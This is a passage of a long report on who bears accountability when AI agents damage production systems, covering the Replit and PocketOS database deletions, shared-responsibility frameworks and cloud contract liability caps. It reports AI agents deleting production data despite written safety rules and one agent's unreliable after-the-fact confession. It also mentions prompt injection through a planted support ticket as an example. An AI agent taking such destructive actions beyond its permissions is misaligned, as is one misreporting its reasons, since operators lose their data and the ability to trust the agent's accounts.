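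Crane also published what he called the agent's confession, in which it listed the safety rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it after Crane demanded an explanation, and a language model can produce a plausible reason whether or not it is true. Replit's agent was wrong about something much easier to check than its reasons for acting. A confession also cannot make an agent accountable, because an agent has no money or job to lose. The episode does show that written rules failed to stop the deletion.

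Railway recovered the database within days, and Abdelwahab says PocketOS got all its data back. Offsite copies had survived, though the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. Railway then changed its API to delay deletions by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make its token choices clearer.

The 48-hour delay is the most useful of these changes. It protects customers whether an agent, a script or a tired engineer makes the request, and it would have saved PocketOS even if every other safeguard had failed again.

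| Case | Agent's vendor | Host | Who took or received the blame | Who restored the data | Payment reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Replit | Replit | Replit, which accepted it | Lemkin, using Replit's rollback | Refund promised |
| Grigorev | Anthropic | AWS | Grigorev, who blamed himself | Grigorev, with AWS support | None |
| PocketOS | Cursor | Railway | Cursor and Railway, according to Crane; Railway accepted part of it | Railway | None |

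Whoever was to blame, the host's systems or staff helped restore the data in all three cases, probably because the host keeps the copies. A customer choosing where to let an agent work should therefore ask how the host handles deletions, as well as how the vendor restrains its agent.

### The outages of November 2026

Two outages in November 2026 did far more damage than any of these deletions. Routine changes led to both, and nobody has shown that an AI agent played a part in either.

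On 12 November, Microsoft's email service failed, along with Teams and other Microsoft 365 services. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the failure left 450 million users without their inboxes for nearly a day. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reports that the underlying defect was in a software change that Microsoft began rolling out in July. Microsoft's tests missed it because they used less powerful machines and a different mix of traffic.

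Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) identifies three conditions that exposed the defect. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved onto the email service's gateway servers, and North American use was at its peak. At the worst point, more than 80 per cent of the servers in a key gateway had stopped responding.

Microsoft apologised and blamed its own technology. It said the incident was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to Windows Central's *"We are deeply sorry" Microsoft apologizes for major outage*. Microsoft sells agents, so, like Amazon, it has a commercial reason to clear them of blame. But it has published a detailed explanation that outsiders can examine, while Amazon's public statement about Kiro is much less detailed.

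The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted takeoffs nationwide for about five hours, according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). A newly installed router had overwhelmed the agency's network. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations that day, not all of them caused by the stop, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026).

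The US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, pointed to L3Harris, a contractor that was updating old equipment (Berger and Rose, 2026, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*). Three days after the outage, officials were still considering user error, a problem with the installation or a faulty router. The FAA has since halted further router installations (Richardson, 2026, *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*).

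The arguments about blame look similar to those that follow failures without an AI agent. At the FAA, for example, a contractor, a user and a piece of equipment were all suspected. At Microsoft, the outage came months after the faulty change, so it would be hard to identify one person who should have prevented it. The people who planned the November maintenance presumably didn't know about the defect.

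AI may have contributed indirectly. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said the recent outages happened because companies were patching software vulnerabilities on a "much larger scale". Deutscher connects this to AI models, which have found thousands of vulnerabilities in a few months, leaving people with more changes to make and less time to test them. This risk is plausible, but it explains these two outages poorly, because the FAA's contractor was replacing old equipment and Microsoft's report describes planned maintenance, not a rushed patch.

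### Why a few cases can't give a rate

An operator cannot tell from any of this how often agents damage production without knowing how many changes agents make and what share of the harmful ones become public. Four publicised incidents, for example, could fit very different rates. If one incident in ten becomes public and agents made 100 million changes, the true rate is 0.4 incidents per million changes. If only one in a thousand becomes public and agents made a million changes, the rate is 4,000 per million.

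The publicised cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Lemkin and Crane posted about their losses on X, and Amazon employees talked to a newspaper. Gizmodo points out that the earlier Amazon incident went unnoticed outside the company because it affected no customer-facing AWS service. A firm that restores its data from a backup has little reason to tell anyone. Journalists are also more likely to cover a deletion by an AI agent than one by an engineer, so a comparison of agents with people based on publicised cases could be biased in either direction.

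Nolan cites a closer comparison from CodeRabbit, a code review company. CodeRabbit analysed 470 open-source pull requests in 2025 and found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written code as in human-written code. But it counted flaws that reviewers can find in code, not damage to running systems. AI developers have also released much better models since then.

Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It could check this better than any outsider by counting the production changes its engineers made with and without Kiro, for similar systems and tasks, and comparing what share of each caused an outage. Without those counts, changes made with Kiro could be safer than those made without it, equally safe or several times riskier, and Amazon's statement would still be true.

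## How do shared-responsibility frameworks divide accountability?

The published frameworks largely agree on who should secure each part of an AI system, but they disagree on who should answer for what an agent does. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) shifts accountability from the organisation that uses an agent towards the companies that built it as the agent becomes more autonomous. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) keeps accountability with a single "Agent Owner". If the online shop's agent wrongly restarts the checkout at night, the vendor would be mainly accountable under the Coalition's framework, while the shop would presumably be accountable under the Alliance's.

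The Coalition is an industry group, and contributors to its framework included Cisco, Meta and Anthropic. The Alliance publishes security guidance and keeps a public registry of companies' assessments. Both extend the cloud's shared responsibility model. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) argues that a model for agents must settle who secures what, and also who can act, who can stop the agent, who can prove what happened and who pays.

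### Five layers and one rule

The Coalition divides an AI system into five layers and says there should be "exactly one accountable party per activity". This rule is meant to end a common dispute in which the model's developer blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer and the application team blames the model.

| Layer | What it covers | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| AI Business and Usage | Policies, legal compliance, staff training | The organisation using the system |
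| AI Information | Data, including what an agent may read and remember | The organisation and the model developer |
| AI Application | The agent itself, its tools and its safety systems | The application developer and the agentic provider |
| AI Platform | The services that host and run models | The cloud provider and the model developer |
| AI Model Provider | Training, testing and documenting the model | The model developer |

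The application developer builds the finished product, and the agentic provider supplies the underlying software that lets it plan and use tools. Microsoft fills both roles for Azure SRE Agent. If the shop built its own agent on another company's agent platform, the shop would be the application developer, and its own engineers would bear any accountability that moved to the developer.

The framework works best for deciding who must fix what. Suppose an attacker plants a support ticket with instructions for the agent to rebuild the checkout (prompt injection). Going by the Coalition's chatbot example, the model developer answers for the model's vulnerability to such text, the cloud provider for the isolation that contains the damage, and the application developer for the guardrails that should have blocked the action. The shop answers for what it let the agent reach. All four would know what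 to fix, but the shop still wouldn't know who should explain the lost orders.

### Six levels of autonomy

The Coalition for Secure AI adapted its autonomy levels from a scale for self-driving cars. (It also labels its layers L1 to L5, but here L always means a level of autonomy.)

| Level | Person's role | Agent's authority | Who answers for the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: no automation | Does the work | Gives information only | User or organisation |
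| L1: human-initiated | Starts each action | Takes single steps | User or organisation |
| L2: human-approved | Reviews and approves plans | Acts after approval | Application developer |
| L3: human-supervised | Watches actively | Acts within guardrails | Application developer |
| L4: human-on-loop | Handles exceptions | Acts alone within one domain | Application developer and agentic provider |
| L5: full autonomy | Reviews afterwards | Makes decisions across domains | Application developer and agentic provider |

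At L4 and L5, the organisation remains accountable for setting the agent's boundaries and deciding when a person steps in. The Coalition also advises organisations to record the level of any agent at L3 or above and review it every quarter.

The argument for moving accountability to the developer is that it should follow control. When the agent chooses the steps, instead of an engineer starting each one, the result depends more on the agent's design, which the developer can improve and the engineer can't.

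But the customer often chooses the level. Azure SRE Agent is at L2 in Review mode, and the shop can raise it to L4 by switching a response plan to Autonomous. If the switch also moved the blame for bad restarts to the vendor, the shop would have less reason to be careful. Keeping the shop accountable for the boundaries limits this problem but doesn't remove it, because the shop can set sensible boundaries and still be rash in deciding to stop checking restarts.

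The developer also may not control what causes the harm. In Wang and colleagues' tests, harm depended far more on the situation than on the model. A developer can't correct a customer's misleading database names, though it can design an agent that checks them.

An agent's level can also change between quarterly reviews. An agent in Autonomous mode is at L3 while an engineer watches it and at L4 when no one is watching. On a literal reading, the agentic provider would be accountable during some of the shop's shifts and not others.

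The oddest step is the shift of accountability away from the user between L1 and L2. The Coalition holds the user accountable at L0 and L1 because a person must start or approve every operation. But a person also approves the agent's plans at L2, so by that reasoning the user should be accountable there too. The best defence of the shift is that an approver depends on what the developer shows her. That defence holds if the prompt hid the effect of a command, but it is weak if the prompt was clear and she didn't read it.

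### Who steps in, and how quickly

The Coalition for Secure AI requires that people be able to intervene immediately with any autonomous agent. Developers build the means, and organisations set the policy for using it. The framework offers this table as an example:

| Tier | Intervention | Trigger | Response time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Soft guidance | Minor breach of a threshold | Asynchronous | Automated |
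| T2 | Active redirection | Agent approaches a boundary | 5 minutes | AI operations staff |
| T3 | Pause and review | Breach of policy | 1 minute | Senior AI operations staff |
| T4 | Immediate halt | Safety violation | 10 seconds | Incident commander |
| T5 | Emergency shutdown | "Existential risk" | Immediate | Chief information security officer or another executive |

Few organisations could meet these times with people alone. In the earlier example, the shop's duty manager took 15 minutes to wake up and answer. T5 requires the fastest response from an executive, who is probably the hardest person to reach at 3 a.m. The shop could meet the upper tiers' times by having the executive approve an automatic shutdown months earlier, but then her real decision would be what should trigger it.

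A response within T4's ten-second limit could still come too late, since the agent that deleted PocketOS's data took only nine seconds. The table also leaves open whether the limit runs from when the agent breaks a rule or from when somebody notices. For fast, destructive changes, a delay like Railway's is a better safeguard than a ten-second target.

The tiers are easy to misread because T5 has two meanings. In the framework, it is an emergency shutdown. *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (Chuvala, 2026), an unofficial guide by a practitioner who uses Claude in production, pairs the tiers with the autonomy levels. In that guide, T1 means a person must approve each action beforehand, and T5 means people only audit the agent afterwards. A company that wrote "T5" into a contract without defining it could therefore find that its vendor had agreed to almost the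 opposite of what it intended.

### The Agent Owner

The Cloud Security Alliance started from safeguards instead of layers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) defines five roles:

- A cloud service provider runs the infrastructure.
- A model provider develops and trains the model.
- An orchestrated service provider supplies the platform that connects models to a company's systems.
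- An application provider builds the product that people use.
- An AI customer uses any of these and controls the risks inside its own organisation.

*AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes a matrix of 247 control objectives in 18 domains. Each objective states what a safeguard should achieve, and the matrix records which roles own it. Thirteen of the objectives cover protecting models against threats such as tampering or theft. The package also includes 320 questions that a company can use to assess itself or a supplier. This gives the shop much more to check than the Coalition's five layers do, but it mostly concerns whether safeguards exist, and a well-protected agent can still restart the wrong service.

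The Cloud Security Alliance published its agent model in June 2026 because the matrix didn't fully fit agents, which can remember earlier work, use other companies' tools and pass tasks to sub-agents. The model maps the matrix's controls onto ten layers, from infrastructure up to governance (Cloud Security Alliance, *AI Agents*, 2026). It also creates the role of Agent Owner, who bears "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions".

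"Non-delegable" means the owner can assign the work to others but still has to answer for it. In AWS's pipeline from its operations agent to Kiro, the owner would answer for both agents, so people would know whom to call without first working out which agent made the mistake. NIST's rule that a federal official must accept the risk of running a system has the same advantage.

The drawback is that an owner may have to answer for things it can't control. Microsoft decides when Azure SRE Agent switches to a newer model. If the new version handled memory shortages worse, the shop would be accountable for behaviour it hadn't chosen and may not have had time to test.

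It can also be hard to say who the owner is. The shop is the natural candidate for an agent in its own account, and the provider is for agents on the shared platform. Replit's case is less clear, because Jason Lemkin directed the agent but Replit built it and hosted the database.

### The checkout at L2 and L4

Suppose the shop buys its agent from a small vendor, which built it on another company's agent platform. The shop lets the agent restart the checkout but not delete anything. The agent then misreads a faulty metric and restarts a healthy checkout, which drops hundreds of payments.

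| | Coalition for Secure AI | Cloud Security Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| L2: the duty manager approved the restart | Vendor, for the agent's behaviour; shop, for its policy on approvals | Shop, as Agent Owner |
| L4: the agent restarted the checkout alone | Vendor and platform company together, for the agent's behaviour; shop, for the boundaries | Shop, as Agent Owner |

How far the two frameworks disagree at L2 depends on what the Coalition means by the developer's accountability. The Coalition says the developer must implement the approval workflow. On a narrow reading, the vendor answers for whether the approval prompt worked and showed the right evidence, the shop answers for the manager's decision, and the frameworks nearly agree. On a broad reading, the vendor also answers for proposing a pointless restart, and the frameworks disagree more.

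At L4, the agent acts without approval. Here, the shop set a reasonable boundary, and the agent made a bad decision within it. The Coalition holds the two companies that built the agent accountable, while the Alliance holds the shop accountable. The frameworks would differ less if the shop had carelessly let the agent delete the environment, because the Coalition also holds the organisation accountable for bad boundaries. They therefore differ most when the customer has met its responsibilities.

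OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* is closer to the Alliance's position and states that whoever deployed the agent "remains responsible for the outcome". This position suits a company that sells models and agents, but there is a good reason for it. A shopper whose payment vanished has dealt only with the shop and can't be expected to track down the company that supplies the shop's vendor.

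The two approaches could work together if the shop answered to its shoppers and the vendor answered to the shop. Companies already handle subcontracting this way, and it is probably the most sensible reading of "ultimate" accountability. It would require either accepting that a wrong restart can have more than one accountable party or treating "running a checkout" and "supplying a reliable agent" as separate activities.

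### Can two companies share accountability under a one-party rule?

The Coalition for Secure AI breaks its own rule at L4 and L5, where it gives the developer and the agentic provider "shared accountability" for the agent's behaviour. The rule would be most useful at these levels, because no person has approved the change. If one company fills both roles, as Microsoft does for Azure SRE Agent, the problem stays inside that company. If two companies fill them, the shop could again find its suppliers blaming each other.

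Other parts of the framework are also inconsistent. One matrix sets out the duties under each type of cloud service. For rented infrastructure, its entries for the application layer contradict each other. It describes the layer as "customer-owned", which the Coalition defines as full accountability for the customer, but the provider's entry is "provider-managed", defined as owned and operated by the provider. The framework also gives the agentic provider "primary responsibility" for safety controls on an agent's tools in one place, but only a supporting role in the application's safety systems in another.

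Another table assigns responsibility for the text that enters a model. Responsibility for documents that an agent retrieves is "shared" on a managed platform and falls to the application developer in a finished product. On a managed platform, no single party would be accountable for the old support ticket that recommended rebuilding the checkout. In a finished product, the vendor would be accountable for it, even though the shop wrote the ticket and left it there.

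Chuvala tries to preserve the rule by dividing activities more finely. If one company hosts an application and another hosts its model, keeping the application running is one activity and keeping the model available is another. This works for outages, since it is usually possible to tell which service was down. It works less well for a bad decision, because several activities may have contributed to a single restart. The model may have misread the metric, the vendor's instructions may have favoured quick restarts, and the platform's checks may have let the request through.

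The Coalition for Secure AI's announcement of the framework (2026) leaves a similar gap. In its example, an agent negotiates supply contracts for a financial firm. The platform company is responsible for the software that coordinates the agent's reasoning, the developer for the agent's guardrails and the firm for its own business rules. If the agent accepts terms that it had no authority to accept, the Coalition says the parties should have settled who owns that failure before they deployed the agent. That's good advice, but it leaves the parties to assign responsibility themselves, which the framework was supposed to do.

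A simple fix would be to make the vendor accountable to the customer for the agent's behaviour at L4 and L5, and let the vendor pursue its own suppliers. The shop would then have one company to call, and accountability would still move towards the companies that built the agent.

### What Microsoft, AWS and Google publish

Microsoft's shared-responsibility model for AI has three layers: usage, application and platform. According to Microsoft, a customer that runs its own model on Azure's infrastructure secures the model, the data and the application. A customer that builds on Azure's AI services secures its custom application and how people use it. A customer that uses a finished product such as Copilot manages only the use and the data.

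Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* adds that customers "remain accountable for how AI is applied within their environment", which includes reducing the risk of prompt injection. The Coalition would divide responsibility for that risk among four parties. So if Azure SRE Agent followed malicious instructions in a planted ticket, the shop would bear more of the responsibility under Microsoft's wording than under the Coalition's.

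AWS had no separate responsibility model for AI when the Coalition published its framework in May 2026. It applies its ordinary division of responsibility to each product. For AgentCore, its platform for building and running agents, AWS protects the infrastructure, and the customer's duties depend on which service the customer uses. For AWS Security Agent, which tests customers' software for weaknesses, AWS also protects the AI models and testing agents, but protecting an agent from attackers is different from answering for what it does. AWS also offers a server that lets other agents send requests to its cloud. The server uses the customer's credentials, so AWS relies on the customer's IAM settings to determine what those agents can do.

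AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* recommends that people make the final decision on high-consequence operations at first. The customer would record what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened, then relax the approval requirement for particular types of operation if the record is good. Some limits would stay permanently. AWS also warns that requiring approval for everything makes approval a reflex, "shifting liability to humans who have been placed in a position to fail".

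That is a useful objection to any framework that treats a person's approval as settling who is accountable. If the shop sends its manager 200 approval requests a night, whoever designed that process should answer for the bad one she approves. AWS doesn't draw that conclusion, and mainly advises asking for approval less often.

Google's list of responsibilities for its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform is the most conventional. Google Cloud secures the infrastructure and the platform, while the customer manages access, secures its own applications and monitors them for security incidents. The list doesn't cover harm caused by an agent working as its owner configured it.

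All three providers' frameworks mostly divide security duties, so they are of little help in the checkout case. Nobody attacked the agent, stole a credential or exceeded a permission, so the payments could have been lost even with every security control working.

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is vaguer still. It describes the security of agents as a responsibility shared by model developers, deployers and users. That is true, but it doesn't help a shop decide which of them to contact about a problem.

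### Government and international frameworks

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. The authority asks organisations to limit an agent's risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. It also asks them to divide duties among their own teams and outside suppliers, and to decide which actions, such as irreversible ones, need a person's approval. Like the Alliance, it wants people to remain ultimately accountable. It doesn't follow the Coalition in treating an agent's level of autonomy as a reason to move accountability to the vendor.

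The NIST AI Risk Management Framework lists outcomes to aim for, grouped under governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, sets requirements for the management system an organisation uses to run its AI. Independent auditors can certify that the organisation meets them.

Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor NIST's framework replaces a list of safeguards. By Bregkou's count, ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 145 of the Alliance's 247 objectives, while NIST's framework and its companion profile for generative AI fully cover 18. NIST deliberately leaves most of the detail to other documents, so the low figure doesn't mean its framework is flawed.

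### Has anyone adopted these frameworks?

None of these documents binds anyone unless a contract or a regulator adopts it, though a company can choose to certify itself against some of them. The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that its framework sets no consequences for a party that fails in its duties, and leaves liability and remedies to law, contracts and company policy. The framework isn't a formal standard and doesn't necessarily represent the views of the Coalition's members. Anthropic contributed to the text, for example, but that doesn't commit it to accepting any of the duties.

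Companies show little sign so far of using the Coalition's framework to divide accountability. According to Chuvala, official guides for applying it to particular providers were still only planned in June 2026. A co-author of the framework hosts *CoSAI Wizards*, a set of free assessment tools, but the Coalition hasn't endorsed them. No regulator or major cloud contract appears to have adopted the framework's autonomy levels or its one-party rule.

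The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix has a better record because companies can use it to reassure buyers. The Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes a programme that publishes assessments against the matrix in a public registry. Level 1 requires a self-assessment. Level 2 also requires ISO/IEC 42001 certification from an outside auditor, and the Alliance runs the self-assessment through an automated scoring system.

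Microsoft and Zendesk, a customer service software company, were the first to reach Level 2, in November 2025, according to ThreatCluster's *Cloud Security Alliance Launches STAR for AI Level 2 Certification*. The security company Andesite was only the third, in January 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Andesite AI Secures Cloud Security Alliance AI-STAR Level 2 Certification*. IT Brief Australia reports that the Alliance has since begun to list companies certified under AIUC-1, a separate standard for AI agents.

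These certificates are evidence that a company has safeguards and has let someone examine them. They don't show that anyone has accepted the role of Agent Owner, and the three Level 2 certificates were issued months before the Alliance published the idea of that role. A buyer should also check which products a certificate covers. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* gives Microsoft 365 Copilot, Foundry and GitHub Copilot as examples of products covered by the company's ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but does not name Azure SRE Agent among them.

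For now, a customer that wants accountability divided as either framework proposes has to negotiate it. The Coalition recommends contract clauses on accountability for L5 agents, which make decisions across several domains, but the shop needs one at L4. Its agent reaches that level once it can restart the checkout while everyone is asleep, and the Coalition's framework then no longer names a single company as accountable for the restart.

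## What do cloud contracts say about an agent's mistakes?

Standard cloud contracts leave the customer with nearly all the loss from an agent's mistakes. AWS and Google both hold customers responsible for what happens in their accounts, exclude lost sales, and cap most other claims at a year's fees. Their newer AI clauses mostly confirm this.

Suppose the online shop pays $12,000 a year for AWS Ops Agent. On the busiest weekend of the year, the agent proposes a wrong change to a network route, the duty manager approves it, and the checkout goes down. The shop loses $2,000,000 in sales and spends $50,000 on repairs. Under the 1 June 2026 version of AWS's customer agreement, the shop could probably recover $12,000 at most, and quite possibly nothing.

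### Who is responsible for the change?

Clause 2.1 makes the customer responsible for all activities under its account, no matter who carries them out or whether the customer authorised them. "Agents" in this clause presumably means people or firms acting for the customer, but "all activities" is broad enough to cover what software does. The shop would therefore be responsible for the new route even if no one there had approved it.

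An exception applies where AWS's own breach of the agreement caused the activity. This may not help a customer with a faulty agent, because a mistake is a breach only if AWS promised that it wouldn't happen. Under clause 8, AWS supplies its services "as is" and doesn't promise that they will be free of errors or that customers' data will be safe from loss.

The shop would have a better argument if the agent deleted something, because AWS's documentation rules that out. But clause 11.2 limits the contract to the agreement and a short list of policies that doesn't include the technical documentation, so AWS could argue that it had described the product without promising anything. AWS's service terms still require the customer to comply with the same documentation.

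Clause 2.5 treats the customer as having taken any action the customer permits a "person or entity" to take. An AI agent is neither, but a vendor is an entity, so the clause could plausibly cover an outside vendor's agent working in the shop's account. If the clause also covered AWS's own agent, the shop would be treated as having done what AWS's software did. AWS has little need for that reading, because clause 2.1 already covers that case.

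The AWS Responsible AI Policy (2025) makes customers and their users responsible for "actions taken, and failures to take action" based on their use of AWS's AI services. So the shop also bears the loss if its agent ignores a real alarm.

Companies with many AWS accounts often join them into an organisation under one management account. If all the organisation's features are on, the management account is jointly liable for whatever the other accounts do, so AWS could pursue a parent company over what an agent does in a subsidiary's account. This matters more now that AWS lets teams connect a group of accounts to its agent at once.

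### How much could the shop recover?

Clause 9.1 excludes liability for the $2,000,000. Neither party is liable to the other for lost revenue, profits, customers or goodwill, even if it knew that such losses were possible. The clause also rules out claims for the value of the customer's data and, apart from service credits, for a service being unavailable.

It is less clear whether clause 9.1 excludes the repair costs. The clause also excludes "indirect" and "consequential" losses, and lawyers can dispute which losses those are. The shop would argue that paying engineers to undo a wrong change is a direct result of the change. AWS might reply that the money went on recovering from an outage, or on rebuilding data whose value the contract excludes.

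If the shop won that argument, clause 9.2 would still cap the liability at what the customer paid, in the 12 months before the liability arose, for the services that gave rise to it. If the only such service is the agent, the shop would get $12,000 and bear the other $2,038,000 of the loss.

The shop could recover more if it could attribute the liability to a more expensive service. Suppose it also pays AWS $60,000 a year for networking. If the networking service gave rise to the liability, all $50,000 of repairs would fit under the cap. But that service carried out a valid request, so the liability is more naturally attributed to the agent.

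The cap can also be much lower than $12,000. A shop that had used the agent for only a month might have paid $1,000. AWS re:Post's *Forecasting AWS DevOps Agent costs for your organization* gives a price of $0.498 a minute and an average investigation of eight minutes, or about $4 each. At that rate, $12,000 pays for roughly 3,000 investigations a year. A shop with one incident a day would pay about $1,450 a year, which would also be its cap, although one wrong change could do just as much damage there.

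Credits may lower the cap further. According to AWS (2026), customers with paid support plans receive monthly credits towards the agent's fees, worth 30 to 100 per cent of the previous month's support spending. At 30 per cent, a shop that spent $4,000 on support would get up to $1,200, enough to cover a $1,000 bill for the agent. AWS could then argue that the shop had paid nothing for the agent. The shop would answer that it had paid through its support plan, and the clause doesn't settle the point.

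AWS limits its liability for a preview to what the customer paid for it, so the limit for a free preview is zero. A customer trying AWS Greenlight, which is still in preview, should check this limit first.

Customers in the European Union have somewhat better terms. If they contract with AWS's Luxembourg company, neither the exclusions nor the cap applies to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. An ordinary misdiagnosis is probably neither. Continuing to offer an agent after learning that it regularly corrupted databases might be. (The law can also override some of these clauses.)

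### What the shop could owe AWS

The cap protects both parties, but it doesn't cover the customer's indemnity. Under that indemnity, in clause 7.1, the customer must defend AWS against third-party claims about the customer's use of the services, including activities under its account, and cover the resulting losses.

Suppose a restaurant couldn't order from the shop that weekend and sued AWS for $100,000. The shop would have to pay AWS's defence costs and any award, with no upper limit, but could recover at most $12,000 from AWS for the same outage. In the EU, this indemnity doesn't apply to the extent that AWS's gross negligence or wilful misconduct caused the loss, and some small businesses in Australia have a similar exception.

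Customers in the United States must also take most disputes to arbitration individually. If a bad update made the agent break a hundred shops' systems, each shop would have to pursue its own claim. Most could recover a year's agent fees at best, and few are likely to hire a lawyer for a case worth $12,000. Shops whose claims qualify can still go to small claims court.

### The indemnity AWS added in August 2026

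On 20 August 2026, AWS added its operations agent, under its old name of AWS DevOps Agent, to the list of AI services for which it indemnifies customers. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, shows the wording before and after. AWS Security Agent joined the list at the same time. (The tracker's summary counts Amazon Quick as a third addition, but Quick appears in both versions.)

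Five days later, AWS introduced directed actions, which let the agent change customers' systems. The indemnity covers only intellectual property, though a customer could easily conclude that AWS had also accepted responsibility for those changes.

Under clause 50.10 of its service terms, AWS defends the customer against third-party claims that the AI's output infringes intellectual property, and pays any judgment or settlement, with no cap. If the agent wrote a repair script that copied a software company's code and the company sued the shop, AWS would defend the shop and pay. The indemnity would not cover the loss if the same script wiped the shop's order records, because it applies only to intellectual property claims from third parties.

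The August change added names to the list but did not rewrite the indemnity. The clause still deals with infringement in the copy captured on 2 October, which ConductAtlas' *Generative AI indemnification exclusions* quotes.

Even for infringement, the customer can lose the protection by ignoring AWS's instructions, failing to switch on the available filters or continuing to use the output after receiving notice to stop. The protection covers only generally available features, so output from a preview feature may not be covered.

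AWS doesn't intend its AI services for hazardous environments or critical systems where a failure could seriously injure someone or damage property, and its contract makes the customer responsible for any liability from such use. This clause shouldn't affect an online shop, but a hospital or a water company should ask its lawyers about it before letting an agent restart anything.

### Google Cloud and Microsoft

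Google Cloud's service-specific terms are more explicit about agents. A mid-2026 version makes the customer "solely responsible" for the actions and tasks an agent performs. The customer must also decide whether the agent suits the job, authorise its access to systems, and supervise it in production to avoid harm.

Google applies the same rule whether the agent works under supervision or autonomously, so autonomy does not shift responsibility to the developer as it would under the Coalition for Secure AI's framework.

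Google and AWS both indemnify customers against some infringement claims over AI output. Google's terms exclude an agent's actions from "Generated Output", so this part of its indemnity can't cover a bad restart. AWS's clause is also unlikely to cover one, because a restart rarely infringes copyright.

The general limits on liability are in the main terms of service. The version published on 13 October 2025 (Google Cloud, 2025) excludes liability for lost revenue and profits and caps other damages at the previous 12 months' fees. The change log, which runs to July (Google Cloud, 2026), lists no later change to the cap.

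AWS bases its liability cap on what the customer paid for the services that gave rise to the liability, while Google's clause refers to the fees for its cloud platform services as a group. Suppose the shop spends $300,000 a year with Google, including $12,000 for an agent. Read literally, the clause caps Google's liability at $300,000, enough to cover the whole $50,000 repair bill. The shop would still need a valid claim, which is difficult when it has accepted sole responsibility for what the agent does.

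For pre-release products, Google limits its liability to the lesser of the ordinary cap and $25,000, and offers no service level agreement or indemnity. For products that Google runs on other companies' clouds, the same terms set the limit at the *greater* of a year's fees and $25,000. In May 2026, Google clarified that using a preview component inside a released product doesn't cancel its unrelated commitments, so a released agent that contains a preview model keeps some of its protection.

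Google has had terms for agents since April 2025. According to ConductAtlas's machine-written summary of terms dated 12 October 2026, Google has since extended its restrictions on use to "AI Agents" and made the customer's indemnity cover breaches that involve them. The restrictions cover, for example, high-risk activities, avoiding fees and mining cryptocurrency without permission. If the shop's agent started mining cryptocurrency and somebody sued Google over it, the shop would have to defend Google. But an ordinary mistaken restart wouldn't break any of these restrictions, so the checkout case depends on the clause on sole responsibility.

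Microsoft's standard customer agreement is similar. For subscription products, it limits Microsoft's liability to what the customer paid for the product in the 12 months before the incident, and it excludes lost profits and business interruption. Microsoft's best-known promise about AI output, the Customer Copyright Commitment, also concerns intellectual property. If the shop paid $12,000 a year for Azure SRE Agent, it would be in about the same position as with AWS. Choosing Anthropic's model for the agent wouldn't give the shop a claim against Anthropic under that contract, because Anthropic works as Microsoft's supplier.

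The table applies AWS's and Google's limits to the same loss. The results are the best the shop could expect under the contracts, because they treat its claim as valid and its repair costs as direct losses.

| Agent | Limit | Lost sales of $2,000,000 | Repairs of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, generally available | $12,000, the fees for the agent | Nothing | $12,000 |
| AWS, free preview | Zero | Nothing | Nothing |
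| Google Cloud, generally available | $300,000, all platform fees | Nothing | $50,000 |
| Google Cloud, preview | $25,000 | Nothing | $25,000 |

### Service credits

A service credit is a discount a provider gives when a service falls short of its promised availability. AWS commits to offering a service level agreement for every paid, generally available service. For Amazon API Gateway, which passes requests from apps to the systems behind them, the credit is 10 per cent when monthly uptime falls below 99.95 per cent, 25 per cent below 99 per cent, and 100 per cent below 95 per cent.

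If the gateway failed for 13 hours in a 30-day month, its uptime would be about 98.2 per cent. A shop that paid $400 for it that month would get a $100 credit. The credit depends on the bill, so it would be the same whether the shop lost a few orders or two million dollars.

Credits are due only when the provider's service fails, so they rarely help when a customer's own agent makes a mistake. If the shop's agent sends shoppers' requests to the wrong address, the gateway is still working as configured, and its uptime is unaffected.

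If one of the provider's own agents breaks a shared switch and the gateway goes down, however, the shop can claim a credit without having to show whether an engineer, an agent or a broken cable was to blame. This is the one case in which the shop had no say over the agent, but the credit may be all it gets, because clause 9.1 excludes other claims for unavailability.

Customers may have to ask for credits after an outage. Under AWS's service terms, a customer charged while a service was unavailable "may request" a credit for that charge. AWS's *Amazon CodeGuru Service Level Agreement* (2020) defines a credit as an amount that AWS "may credit back" to an eligible account. AWS gives no credits for periods when it has suspended the customer's access, and its service level agreements don't cover previews.

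Uptime is also a poor measure of an agent's work, because an agent can be available all night and still restart a healthy checkout service ten times.

### When the agent comes from another vendor

A company that buys its agent from an outside vendor has one contract with the vendor and another with its cloud provider, and each may direct it to the other company when the agent makes a mistake. The licence from Autonoma, which sells agents for software development and operations through AWS's marketplace, shows how this can happen, though one small vendor can't represent the whole market.

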